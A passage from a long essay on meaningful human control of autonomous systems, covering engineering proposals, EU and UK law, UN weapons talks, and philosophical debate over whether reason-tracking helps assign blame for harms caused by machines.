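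Hess's view would also give a different answer in the case that started the discussion, that of autonomous weapons. She counts the military among the highly organised groups that her account may cover. If an army has its own reasons-responsive mechanism, it might be to blame for what its weapons do even when every officer and engineer has an excuse. That would not satisfy Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose tracing condition requires an individual human who understands both the weapon and their own position.

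## What engineers and regulators are asked to achieve

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave designers two conditions to meet, but engineers cannot build or inspectors check a system that tracks reasons without knowing what to measure. Researchers have since been trying to supply the details, many of them at Delft University of Technology, where both philosophers worked. Lawmakers and diplomats have written their own rules about human control of machines, mostly using different terms.

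For engineers, *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2021) proposes four properties that a system should have if people are to stay in control of it and responsible for it. The European Union's AI Act and the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act both became law in 2024. The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons produced eleven guiding principles in 2019, and the states involved later drafted a longer text. The table compares what each requires.

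| | Property required | What must have it | Who must show it | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | Four properties, each a matter of degree | People and AI working together | Designers and developers | People lack meaningful control; no penalty |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can oversee it effectively | A high-risk AI system | The company that supplies it | Fines or removal from the market |
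| Automated Vehicles Act | It drives safely and legally with nobody watching | A vehicle with a self-driving feature | The company that seeks authorisation | No authorisation, or loss of it |
| UN guiding principles | People remain responsible for decisions to use weapons | Weapons and the chain of command | States | No sanction |

### Four properties of a system under control

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues illustrate their properties with two systems. One is a car that can complete a whole trip by itself while a driver supervises. The other scores job applicants from video interviews, using their words, facial expressions and tone of voice.

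The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain* and stay within it. Car makers already use "operational design domain" for the conditions, such as types of road and weather, in which their automation is designed to work. The moral version covers what the system ought to do as well as what it can do. A hammer can injure someone, for example, but that is not an acceptable use of it. According to the paper, the boundaries of such a domain will stay blurred because people disagree about morality and much of what matters is hard to measure, so people should decide when the system may cross them and whether to use it at all.

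People and machines should also have compatible models of each other and of the task. If the driver thinks the car is steering but its software is designed to rely on the driver to steer, the car goes unsteered. In hiring, the employer and the applicants need to mean roughly the same thing by "creativity", and the software needs to use a similar definition.

The third property concerns ability, authority and responsibility. Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability:

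responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

A driver may have full authority to take the wheel, but if hours of idle supervision have dulled her attention, she lacks the ability to use that authority well. A manager who signs whatever list the hiring software produces is in a similar position. The paper's aim is to prevent such people from becoming scapegoats. A designer can restore the balance between the driver's ability and her responsibility by making it easier for her to intervene or by making her responsible for less, and the inequality gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

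Finally, there should be explicit links between what the machine does and what people decided. A person who makes a morally important decision about the system should know at the time that she is responsible for it, and after any outcome it should be easy to identify the decisions that led to it. To make this possible, the paper proposes logging all the relevant decisions, though it acknowledges that this may be more than the original tracing condition demands. Logs help other people find out who is responsible, but they do not create that responsibility.

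Three of the four properties could be useful even to someone who cared only about safety. The fourth, the limit on responsibility, instead protects people from unfair blame. A system that completely lacks any one of the properties is not under meaningful human control, and a system with all four may still not be. The paper gives no threshold for any of them, and how much of each is enough depends on the context.

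### Scoring a car against three people's reasons

Later work on cars has tried to be more definite. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) argues that tracking is a better basis for guidelines on everyday driving than a fixed ethical theory, because it lets a car respond to people's reasons in a particular setting. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, offers principles for any autonomous system. They include involving everyone with a stake in the design, updating the machine and retraining its users as experience grows, and building in redundancy, which he notes the theory had not mentioned before. He also maps who can influence a system, from its user up to the government. He does not cover how to build a machine that acts on human reasons, which is probably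 the hardest part for an engineer.

In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025) try to measure how well a car's path fits the reasons of the people it affects. In their simulation, a car comes up behind a cyclist riding at 5 km/h on a rural road. The opposite lane is empty, but the road markings forbid overtaking. A policymaker wants the car to obey the law, the driver wants to go faster, and the cyclist wants plenty of room and no car following her. The car can stay behind her or overtake with a small, medium or large gap.

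Each person gives every path T a score F(T) between 0 and 1, averaged over the time it takes. The total is

S(T) = B(w) × [w₁F₁(T) + w₂F₂(T) + w₃F₃(T)]

where the weights w say how much each person counts and add up to 1. B is a "balance function". It equals 1 when everyone counts equally, shrinks as the weights become unequal, and is 0 if someone counts for nothing.

With equal weights, the highest-scoring path is the small-gap overtake, which breaks the law and passes closest to the cyclist. Staying behind the cyclist scores lowest. Other weights favour other paths, and a slight adjustment to the weights can abruptly change which path scores highest. The paper says it does not endorse illegal overtaking and has no method for choosing the right weights.

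The result also depends on less visible choices in how the scores are calculated. The policymaker's score for a car on the wrong side of the road is e^(−0.2d), where d is the distance in metres. At 3.5 metres, the width of a lane, the score is still about 0.5. The driver's score is e^(−0.2t), where t is the number of seconds since his patience ran out, and it falls to about 0.14 after ten seconds. Because both formulas use 0.2, one metre on the wrong side lowers the policymaker's score by the same proportion as one second of impatience lowers the driver's. This equivalence would be hard to defend as a moral judgement, but it helps make overtaking the preferred option.

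The balance function is meant to stop designers from ignoring anyone, but it cannot do this very well because it depends only on the weights. It multiplies the scores of all four paths by the same number, so it never changes which path ranks first. If a designer gives the driver a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.2 each, every score falls by more than half, but the car still takes the path those weights favour.

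Still, every car's software makes trade-offs of this kind somewhere, and writing the weights down lets an inspector see and dispute them.

### Testing whether a model responds to reasons

That method scores paths without examining how the system chose them. *CARE-Drive* (Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether giving an AI model reasons changes its decisions. The team showed three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 an image of a similar road with a cyclist ahead, described the traffic, and asked whether to overtake. Most of the experts the team used as a reference had recommended overtaking when the road was clear, despite the double solid line.

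Without further guidance, all three models stayed behind the cyclist in all 30 runs of each set-up. The researchers then added thirteen kinds of reason from interviews with experts, such as safety, legality, comfort and fairness. With these reasons, the largest model overtook in 20 of 30 runs, the middle one in 15 and the smallest in none. When the researchers also told the models to reason step by step, the counts rose to 30, 28 and 8.

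So the added text changed the decisions, but it is less clear that the models were responding to the reasons in it. They were instructed always to put avoiding physical harm first and to weigh the other considerations, including legality, against each other. A model that had treated the law as fixed was now told that the law could be outweighed. A chauffeur who hears the same from his employer may also start crossing solid lines, without becoming any more sensitive to the comfort of cyclists.

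The next stage tested tracking better because it held the reasons fixed and varied the facts. The researchers took the largest model, put an oncoming car in the scene and ran each of 120 combinations of conditions 30 times. They fitted a logistic regression, a standard way to estimate how each condition affects the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. In the starting case, a collision with the oncoming car is 1.7 seconds away, the car has followed the cyclist for 12 seconds, and the model may explain itself at any length.

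| Change to the starting case | Estimated chance of overtaking |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| Collision 8.5 seconds away | 74.3% |
| Another car waiting behind | 34.9% |
| Passenger in a hurry | 5.6% |
| 24 seconds behind the cyclist | 11.9% |
| Model must explain itself in a few sentences | 0.2% |

The model paid attention to the gap in the traffic, as a good driver would. It made almost no difference how long the car had been trailing the cyclist, although that was supposed to represent both her discomfort and the driver's delay. A passenger in a hurry made the model more cautious, which surprised the researchers. (It might be wise not to let an impatient passenger influence one's overtaking, so this is not obviously a failure.)

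The last row is the most damaging because the permitted length of an explanation had a larger effect than anything on the road, even though it is not a reason for or against overtaking a cyclist. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues point out that the mercury in a thermometer should stay still when only the humidity changes. By that standard, the permitted length should have had no effect.

The method is also somewhat circular. The researchers chose the prompt for this stage largely because it made the model agree with the experts, so later agreement is weak evidence of anything. They acknowledge this, and say that their results show an association between reasons and decisions, not how the model uses reasons internally. GPT-4.1 was already an old model when the paper appeared, and newer ones may do better. The test would work on any of them, and it addresses the problem of the huskies in the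 snow more directly than a record of safe trips could.

### Feeling in control of a car

Unlike those two studies, *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) involved drivers. In a driving simulator, 24 participants overtook slower traffic in a car that did part of the steering. In every automated trial, the car veered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash. In one mode, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel all the time. In the other, the automation stopped applying force when the driver pushed hard enough, and resumed once she relaxed.

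After each trial, the drivers rated statements based on three of the four properties, such as whether they had sufficient control and felt responsible. The more a driver and the automation steered against each other, the less she felt that the car understood her intentions. Drivers reacted faster to the failure when they shared the steering continuously with the automation.

Drivers who reacted more slowly tended to report more control, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Perhaps people who felt comfortable were in less of a hurry to intervene. Whatever the explanation, a driver's sense of control is poor evidence that she could stop the car from hitting someone. Her sense of responsibility for a crash is also poor evidence of whether she could have prevented it. The researchers present the study as a trial of their method, and a sample of mostly young people from one university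 would not support much broader conclusions.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 14* applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including those that screen job applicants. It requires suppliers to design these systems so that people can oversee them. An overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret or disregard its output, and stop the system. She must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

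This resembles the part of the tracing condition that concerns understanding the machine. Article 14 has no equivalent of the other part, which requires someone to understand that people may rightly hold her to account. Oversight under the article is instead meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The article does not mention moral reasons or say that anyone should be responsible when harm occurs.

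Suppose an employer appoints an overseer who understands the hiring software perfectly and accepts that she must answer for any unfair rejection, but who has no time to look at individual decisions. She could meet the tracing condition, but her oversight would fail the standard of Article 14 because it would not help the applicants. One could sensibly argue, though the Act does not state it, that fundamental rights are moral reasons and that a system tracks reasons when its overseers protect those rights.

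Article 14 also does not directly govern autonomous weapons or self-driving cars, the two machines that philosophers discuss most. The Act excludes military systems and leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, which are to take the Act's requirements into account.

The EU's rules for high-risk uses of AI such as hiring will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). Lawmakers postponed the rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the law, but by October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one for high-risk systems, on quality management. Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, complains in *A Frozen Clock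 and a Frozen Problem* (2026) that the changes mainly gave the EU more time.

Drafting a standard for oversight will be difficult. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when an overseer understands a system's limitations well enough. It is much easier to check that a stop button exists than that someone would press it in time.

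### The UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Unlike the AI Act, which requires that a person be able to watch the machine, the British Act covers vehicles that nobody needs to watch. To be authorised as self-driving, a vehicle must be able to travel "safely and legally" without anyone monitoring it in order to step in. "Legally" here means with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. The government must also publish safety principles designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

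That phrase comes from the law of blame. Under British law, a person commits the offence of careless driving if she drives below the standard of a competent and careful driver. The 2024 Act turns this test of a driver's fault into a standard for approving vehicles, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned guidance control into a design requirement. The meaning changes in a similar way, because a driver can be convicted for one careless moment, however good her record, whereas a level of safety describes how a whole class of vehicles performs.

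The Act does not mention reasons. A careful driver could be described as someone who responds to the reasons that matter on the road, but a vehicle could match her safety record without tracking all of them. For example, it could brake at every shadow and never respond to anyone's wish to get home.

Sometimes lawmakers have already written the relevant reasons into the law. In Britain, drivers may cross a solid white line to pass a cyclist who is travelling at 10 mph or less, if the road is clear. Suryana and colleagues' dilemma, in which the law conflicts with everyone's convenience, would hardly arise there, because a car that obeyed the rule would also do what the experts recommended.

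Under the Act, someone in the driving seat who may have to take over is the "user-in-charge". While the self-driving feature is engaged, she generally commits no offence through the way the vehicle drives. If the vehicle signals her to take over, her immunity ends once the time the law allows for doing so has passed. She remains responsible for other things, such as insurance. This is the easier way to satisfy Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues' inequality, because the law gives her little responsibility to match her limited control.

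The company responsible for the vehicle, called the authorised self-driving entity, must make sure that the vehicle continues to meet the standard. Regulators can fine the company or withdraw the authorisation, and it is a crime to withhold safety information or give false information. The Act also provides for inspectors to investigate incidents, with the stated purpose of reducing the risk of harm, not establishing blame. Much of this depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027, with small pilot services from spring 2026.

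### The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Responsibility is much more prominent in the weapons talks held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. One of the 2019 guiding principles states that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines". Another calls for a responsible chain of human command and control. The principles do not legally bind states, but they include human responsibility, which the AI Act's article on oversight leaves out.

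In the years that followed, a group of government experts worked on elements of a possible agreement, under a mandate to report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so any state can block a text. By 2025, the chair's draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the use of these weapons, which avoids the disputed word "meaningful". The draft links such control to compliance with the laws of war, and the measures it lists include limits on a weapon's targets and on where and how long it operates.

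The draft does not say that a weapon must track moral reasons, but that interpretation is most natural here because an attacker has to respond to reasons to obey the laws of war. These laws require an attacker to distinguish civilians from combatants, and to refrain if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

However, it is the human attacker who has to respond. Suppose a commander sends a weapon into a stretch of desert, where it will fire at any large vehicle and shut itself down after an hour. The weapon can't tell a tank from a school bus, but she has good evidence that only enemy tanks are there. She might still satisfy the draft, because she used her judgement in choosing the place and time. On the demanding reading of the tracking condition, the weapon fails because it would also fire at a bus. A defender of tracking could answer that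 the desert and the time limit are part of the system, like the separate lane that keeps cyclists away from a self-driving car. Whether the system tracks the relevant reasons would then depend on how likely a bus is to appear.

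## Whose reasons, and which kind, the system should track

The reasons in the tracking condition could include a driver's wish to get home, the speed limit, or the child who has just run into the road. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow all of these and leave designers to decide which matter in each setting.

Whether tracking has anything to do with blame depends on what we mean by a reason. If a reason is what a person has in mind when she acts, a system that tracks her reasons does what she wants, and if it does harm, we know whose wishes it was carrying out. A reason can also be a fact that counts for or against an act, in which case a system that tracks reasons behaves as it should. But a child in the road is a reason to brake no matter who is driving, so this kind of reason does not help us identify anyone in particular to blame.

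### From steering right to doing well at work

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, try to put all these reasons in order. They start from John Michon's 1985 model in traffic psychology, which divides driving into planning the trip, manoeuvring in traffic and operating the controls. On their reading of Michon, a person controls a car to the extent that it responds to her at any of these levels. They find this condition too weak, since someone who only tells a robot taxi where to go would count as controlling it, even if she did not know how it drives.

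Suppose a car steers right because the driver wants to leave the motorway. She wants to leave because she is going home. She wants to be home early so that she can sleep, and she wants to sleep so that she will do well at work the next day. All of these reasons help explain why the car steers right. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio arrange such reasons on a scale from near ("proximal") to distant ("distal"). Near reasons, such as the intention to steer right, are simpler and usually closer in time to what the car does. Only the order of the reasons matters, so someone's decision on Earth to steer a Mars rover is nearer than the plan for the mission, even if the rover responds fourteen minutes later.

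The scale extends beyond the driver to traffic laws and social norms at the distant end, which express the reasons of governments and whole societies. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio think it is important to identify whose reasons these are, because this helps determine who is, or could be, in control of the system.

They apply the scale to a fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a lorry crossing the road. The car would have slowed if the driver had braked, so it responded to his near intentions. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car did not respond to that. It failed to detect the lorry, and it had no way to slow down and pull over when he ignored its warnings to stay alert. They conclude that more automation can sometimes give people more control.

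As an example of how a designer might use the scale, they propose two rules for a car:

1. Respond to a near reason if and only if it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Respond to the nearest reason that the first rule allows.

In one imagined case, Lucy insists on driving herself home through thick fog. The car lets her until she is about to hit a wreck she cannot see. It then steers around the wreck, because her intention to drive straight on conflicts with her plan to get home safely. In a second case, John reaches the same wreck on autopilot. He knows he ought to stop and help, but he is tired and tries to accelerate away. The car disables the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to get out and help, because the duty to rescue people is more distant than his plan to go home.

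The rules work well for Lucy and John because the distant reasons in their stories happen to be good ones. Suppose a driver on her way to catch a flight slows down because her passenger feels sick. No law sets a speed for driving with a sick passenger. Her plan to catch the flight is the more distant reason, so under the rules the car should apparently keep up its speed. Distance measures how directly a reason shapes what the car does, which is a poor guide to how much the reason matters. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not claim otherwise, and they say that which reasons a car should track is a moral question on which reasonable people may disagree.

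### Reasons people have and reasons they act on

Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, objects that the intentions, plans, goals, values and norms on this scale are not, strictly speaking, reasons. He distinguishes a *normative reason*, which is a fact that counts in favour of an act, from a *motivating reason*, which is what a person acts on and which he takes to be a belief combined with a desire. Alida brings an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and does not want to get wet. If the day stays dry, she had a motivating reason to bring it but no normative reason.

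Both kinds of reason can be near or distant. A driver may steer right because she believes the exit is there, and head home because she believes sleep will help her at work. She could be wrong about either belief.

Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory must be about them. A drug addict acts on motivating reasons, since she wants the high and believes the drug will give it to her. If responding to such reasons were enough, she would have the control that responsibility requires. But Fischer and Ravizza excuse her because she cannot act on the facts that count against taking the drug, such as the better life she would have without it. A requirement on machines that draws its plausibility from their theory must therefore also concern normative reasons.

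Some philosophers hold that all of a person's reasons are connected to what that person cares about. Veluwenkamp replies that many of them mean what the person would care about under ideal conditions. Even on their view, it would be a mistake to build a machine that tracked what people actually want.

His reading also makes better sense of Lucy and John. The wreck in her lane was a reason for Lucy to steer around it, and the people who might be hurt were a reason for John to stop, although he did not want to. We do not need to know how distant these reasons were.

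Researchers have not settled on this reading. In 2025 Liu and Xu still described tracking as recognising and carrying out people's moral intentions, and *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* described it as responding to the reasons people give for their decisions. Suryana and colleagues come closer to Veluwenkamp when they refer to reasons that justify decisions. An engineer who follows Liu and Xu will try to find out what the people in charge want the machine to do, but following Veluwenkamp also means asking whether they are right to want it.

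Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that machines should track only normative reasons. If a passenger wants revenge on a neighbour and tells her car to run over his flower bed, it seems fine for the car to refuse. But suppose a gambling addict tells her car to take her to a casino, where she will gamble away her child's college fund. She has very good reason not to go, but it seems wrong for the car to refuse. Kozlovski suggests that designers could deal with this by programming the car not to evaluate its passengers' destinations.

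Veluwenkamp could reply more directly that an adult's request to go somewhere is itself a reason to take her there, and usually a strong one, because people should be free to run their own lives. On this view, people's wishes still count in the machine's decisions, but as facts to weigh against other facts.

### The incompatibility argument

If tracking concerns normative reasons, it is not obvious how it could help us find the person responsible for a harm. Veluwenkamp argues that it cannot do so if certain well-known moral theories are true:

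1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible if a system causes harm.
2. The tracking condition plays an important role in telling us this.
3. If all reasons are agent-neutral, meaning roughly that they are the same for everyone, the tracking condition cannot play that role.
4. So the account is incompatible with any theory on which all reasons are agent-neutral.

The demand that the account identify someone responsible comes from Sparrow's argument about autonomous weapons. Veluwenkamp points out that there may be a responsible person whom nobody can identify, because so many people helped to build the machine or because its software is too opaque. He thinks a good answer to Sparrow must ensure that someone is responsible and that we can tell who. Suppose we counted a weapon as under meaningful human control whenever it chose the option with the fewest casualties.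 The aim would be noble, but this standard would not help us find out who was responsible if the weapon killed someone unjustly.

Veluwenkamp relies on the writings of the account's supporters for the claim that tracking helps to identify this person. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio ask whose reasons a system responds to in order to determine who controls it. Veluwenkamp also quotes a 2018 paper by Calvert and others on lorries driving in convoy, which holds drivers fully responsible to the extent that the vehicle responds to their intentions. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven rely mainly on tracing to identify this person, but they too say that a system that does not track reasons lacks the kind of control that grounds moral responsibility.

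The third premise depends on a distinction Thomas Nagel introduced between *agent-relative* reasons, which refer back to the person who has them, and *agent-neutral* reasons, which do not. If you visit your mother because she is your mother, your reason is agent-relative. If you visit her because it will create happiness, your reason is agent-neutral, and you would have an equally strong reason to visit a stranger who would enjoy it as much.

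Classical utilitarians believe that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. Many of their opponents disagree and think, for example, that you have a reason not to steal even if your theft would prevent several thefts by other people.

Suppose that classical utilitarianism is true and a car is about to hit a pedestrian. The harm she would suffer is equally a reason for the driver, the engineer and the regulator to prevent the collision. If the car brakes, it has tracked a reason that all three share. Since the driver has no reasons that the engineer lacks, we cannot determine which of them is responsible from the reasons the car tracks. Motivating reasons do not raise this problem, because each person's beliefs and desires are her own.

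People with the same reasons can still differ in what they are able to do. For example, only the driver could have pressed the brake, and only the engineer could have changed the software. A sensible utilitarian would take this into account in deciding whom to hold responsible. But this does not rescue tracking, because it identifies the responsible person by her abilities and knowledge, which tracing was supposed to deal with.

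The problem also arises for people who aren't utilitarians. Most people think that danger to a pedestrian gives anyone who could prevent it a reason to do so. Such reasons are among the most important in designing cars, but even if a car responded to them perfectly, we would learn nothing from that about who is responsible.

### Three ways out

Veluwenkamp describes three ways to escape the argument. One is for supporters of the account to deny that all reasons are agent-neutral. He thinks this would be a serious drawback, because the account would then depend on rejecting a large family of moral theories that many ordinary people accept in some form. It would be strange if we had to refute utilitarianism before we could say whether a car was under control.

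They could instead say that tracking concerns motivating reasons. This is consistent with every moral theory, but they could no longer support their account by appealing to theories like Fischer and Ravizza's and would need another justification.

Veluwenkamp prefers to give up the claim that tracking helps to assign responsibility. On this view, a system should track the relevant normative reasons, whoever has them, and tracing alone determines who is responsible.

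This is the neatest of the three, but it gives up more than it may seem to, because responsiveness to reasons no longer helps decide who is open to blame. Only the part of the account derived from ownership still concerns responsibility.

### Reasons that belong to a role

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, think tracking can still help assign responsibility. In their example, a woman who leads a research group uses an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) to manage her correspondence. The agent handles dozens of messages an hour, so she cannot check each decision. Instead, she sets out beforehand, in a "normative agenda", what the agent is for, what it may not do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. From time to time she reviews what it has done and revises the agenda.

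They describe this as a way to make the agent track distant reasons. Suppose that every meeting the agent declines for its user in a week clashes with something else. Students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals may still go to them. Each refusal looks reasonable on its own, but the overall pattern conflicts with her commitment to supervising them.

Baum and colleagues agree with Veluwenkamp that the reasons must be normative, but they think a person's roles make such reasons hers. As a supervisor, she has a reason to make time for her own students, and as a member of her institution, she has a reason to keep unpublished work confidential. Confidentiality may ultimately rest on considerations that apply to everyone, but it becomes her concern through her position. So the agent tracks *her* reasons, which is why we can use tracking to attribute responsibility to her.

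In return, they accept that the reply works only if there is a person in some role whose reasons the system tracks. They restrict their account to a single such person, and leave out cases in which several people share oversight, several AI agents negotiate with one another, or an institution is in charge. This excludes much of what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted to cover. A self-driving car has to respond to its passenger, its manufacturer and the legislature, and a weapon has a chain of command behind it.

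Even within this limit, her role seems to be the main reason she has to answer for what the agent does. If the agent ignored the agenda and turned away every student, it would have failed to track her reasons, but the students would still go to her for an explanation because she is their supervisor. Baum and colleagues themselves hold that she can owe people an explanation for a harm that was not her fault.

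Tracking can help with the narrower task of locating the mistake once we know who might have made it. If the agent followed the agenda, we should look at what she wrote. If the agent departed from a reasonable agenda, Baum and colleagues look to the company that supplied the agent.

Their example also complicates Veluwenkamp's distinction. The agenda contains what she *believes* her reasons to be. If she forgets to mention her students, an agent that follows it perfectly will neglect them. Baum and colleagues expect such omissions, which is why they want her to keep revising it. But any machine that responds to normative reasons has to rely on someone's judgement about what those reasons are. The distinction still matters because it determines what counts as a mistake. If the agent only had to track her motivating reasons, neglecting the students would not be a mistake until she noticed and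 minded.

### The commander and the unlawful attack

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the laws of war, but successfully uses it in an unlawful attack to gain a military advantage. They say both of their conditions are met. She understands the weapon and her own position, which satisfies the tracing condition. The weapon also responds to her reasons, although they are the wrong ones. They consider her clearly culpable, and infer that a system can be under meaningful human control and still do something terrible.

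This verdict on tracking makes sense only if motivating reasons count. Suppose a second commander sends the same weapon against the same target as she did, but because his superiors have assured him, credibly but falsely, that it will spare civilians. The weapon does not do what he wants, so it fails to track his reasons, and he has an excuse. Tracking is a good guide to blame here, since the weapon tracks the reasons of the guilty commander but not those of the innocent one.

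But this condition is a bad guide for engineers. The two commanders have the same weapon, and it counts as under control in the first case because the first commander does not mind killing civilians. A manufacturer could satisfy the condition by finding less scrupulous customers. Engineers should not aim to build a weapon that does whatever its owner wants, and the condition would do nothing to protect the people the weapon is aimed at.

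If normative reasons count, the weapon fails the tracking condition whoever launches it, because the presence of civilians makes no difference to what it does. That gives engineers the right aim. But tracking is necessary for meaningful human control, so on this view the first commander's attack was not under such control, although she planned it, understood it and got what she wanted. Veluwenkamp introduces meaningful human control as the kind of control that makes a person responsible, and it would be absurd to conclude that she lacked it, because she is clearly culpable.

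Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to use both readings. Earlier in the same discussion, they agree with critics who say that current weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that the laws of war require. The commander's weapon cannot follow that reasoning either, but they say it meets the condition.

Veluwenkamp's preferred solution gives the right verdicts here. The commander meets the tracing condition, so she is responsible, and the weapon fails the tracking condition, so nobody should have built or used it. But the solution also implies that someone can be fully responsible for what a system does when the system is not under meaningful human control. Supporters of the account would have to stop saying that responsibility requires such control.

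Tracing also leaves out people's motivating reasons. Suppose the engineer who designed the weapon knew its limits, warned the army in writing never to use it near civilians, and accepts that people may hold her to account for her design. She meets the tracing condition as fully as the commander does, but she is much less to blame, if she is to blame at all. The commander wanted this attack and used the weapon to carry it out. The commander's motivating reasons are a large part of why we blame her, but an account omits them if tracking concerns only normative reasons and tracing concerns only what people understand.

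Fischer and Ravizza's theory applies easily to the commander because it lets us treat her and the weapon separately. Like the book thief, she was able to respond to the reasons against what she did, but didn't. We can blame her without knowing whether the weapon could also respond to normative reasons. The puzzle arises because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven combine the person and the machine into one mechanism, and then need a single answer about which reasons it responds to. It would be better to hold the weapon to normative reasons and judge the people separately.

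### When the reasons do not settle the matter

An engineer who accepts all this may still find that the normative reasons do not determine what the machine should do. Kozlovski calls this *reasons underdetermination*. It occurs when neither of two options is better, but they are not equally good either. In his example, taken from the philosopher Joseph Raz, someone has to choose between a career in law and a career as a clarinettist. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary in law ought to make law the better choice, but often it would not. More information or computing power may not help, because there is no common unit for comparing the two lives.

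Kozlovski thinks that reasons often fail to settle what a system should do, and that existing approaches to tracking do not deal with such cases. Veluwenkamp tells designers to build systems that track normative reasons, but these are often the reasons that leave a choice open. Designers can tell a system to ignore some reasons, but the remaining ones may still not settle the choice.

He is less convincing about the scale of near and distant reasons. He takes it to require a numerical value for each reason, and so a common unit for all of them. But Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the order matters, and they order reasons by distance, not importance. A simpler problem with their rules is that they don't determine what a car should do when two equally distant reasons conflict.

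Underdetermination makes it harder to say what it means for a system to comply with the tracking condition. Let P(c) be the set of options that the reasons permit in circumstances c, and let s(c) be what the system does in those circumstances. The most that an inspector can demand is that

s(c) ∈ P(c)

for all, or nearly all, of the circumstances in which people will use the system. If P(c) contained only one option each time, there would be a single correct way for the system to behave. But if it often contains several, two systems can treat the same people in opposite ways and both comply.

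Kozlovski describes software that recommends giving an organ to patient A when the reasons would equally have justified giving it to patient B. The doctor may have to defend this choice. She could mention A's age or general health, but other considerations favoured B, so she cannot say that the balance of reasons favoured A. Some theorists want software to make no recommendation in such cases. Kozlovski replies that this could make the software much less useful if such cases are common.

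Now suppose that the software chooses the man whenever the reasons leave it open whether a man or a woman should receive the organ. Each choice is permissible, so the software passes the test case by case, but the pattern is clearly unjust. Its choices depend on something that is not a reason, just as GPT-4.1's decisions to overtake depended on how long an explanation it could give. That alone does not show that the software fails to track reasons, because when the reasons do not settle a choice, something else has to, even if it is only a coin toss. An inspector therefore needs to know what may legitimately settle it, such as a lottery, a waiting list or a doctor's decision, but the tracking condition does not specify this.

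Kozlovski discusses the philosopher Ruth Chang's view that a person facing an open choice can commit herself to one option and thereby give herself a new reason to choose it. Someone who decides to be a clarinettist may be doing this. It is harder to see how software could do it for a hospital. If the designers decided in advance which considerations would take priority, the software would be following their commitment, and patient B could reasonably ask what gave them the right to make it.

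Guidance control concerns a capacity, so a person can have it even when the reasons leave a choice open. A doctor who gives an organ to patient A can have guidance control of that choice as long as she could have responded to a decisive reason to give it to patient B. But when we judge a system by its behaviour, finding that it tracked the relevant reasons may show only that A was an acceptable choice. B's family would still not know why the organ went to someone else, or who made that decision.

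## Does the requirement still have anything to do with blame?

In 2022 Veluwenkamp wanted to keep tracking as a standard for machines and leave blame to tracing. In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), he and the philosopher Frank Hindriks argue that the worry about missing blame was always mistaken, because responsibility gaps don't exist. In their view, some of the harm that machines cause is nobody's fault, and the blame for the rest belongs to people such as designers, manufacturers and regulators. They think we should worry instead that a machine may expose people to too much risk because it lacks the control it ought to have.

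If they are right, the requirement that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took from a theory of responsibility is really a safety requirement, and an engineer could meet it without considering who deserves blame.

### The incoherence argument

In 2024 Veluwenkamp and Hindriks defined a responsibility gap as a situation in which an artificial agent has done something for which blame is fitting, although it is impossible to blame any human being for it. By "artificial agent" they mean an autonomous machine or an organisation such as a corporation. They argue that nothing could fit this definition:

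1. An artificial agent did something for which blame is fitting.
2. It is impossible to blame any human being for it.
3. Whenever blame is fitting, someone has a reason to attribute it.
4. Nobody has a reason to attribute blame unless attributing it is possible.
5. So whenever blame is fitting, attributing it is possible.
6. So 1 and 2 cannot both be true.

They take premise 3 to be true by definition, because they call a response "fitting" only if there is a reason for it. The premise seems to hold even for a funny joke told at a funeral, where amusement is fitting but everyone has reason not to laugh. A mourner who keeps a straight face presumably does so because other reasons outweigh the reason to laugh.

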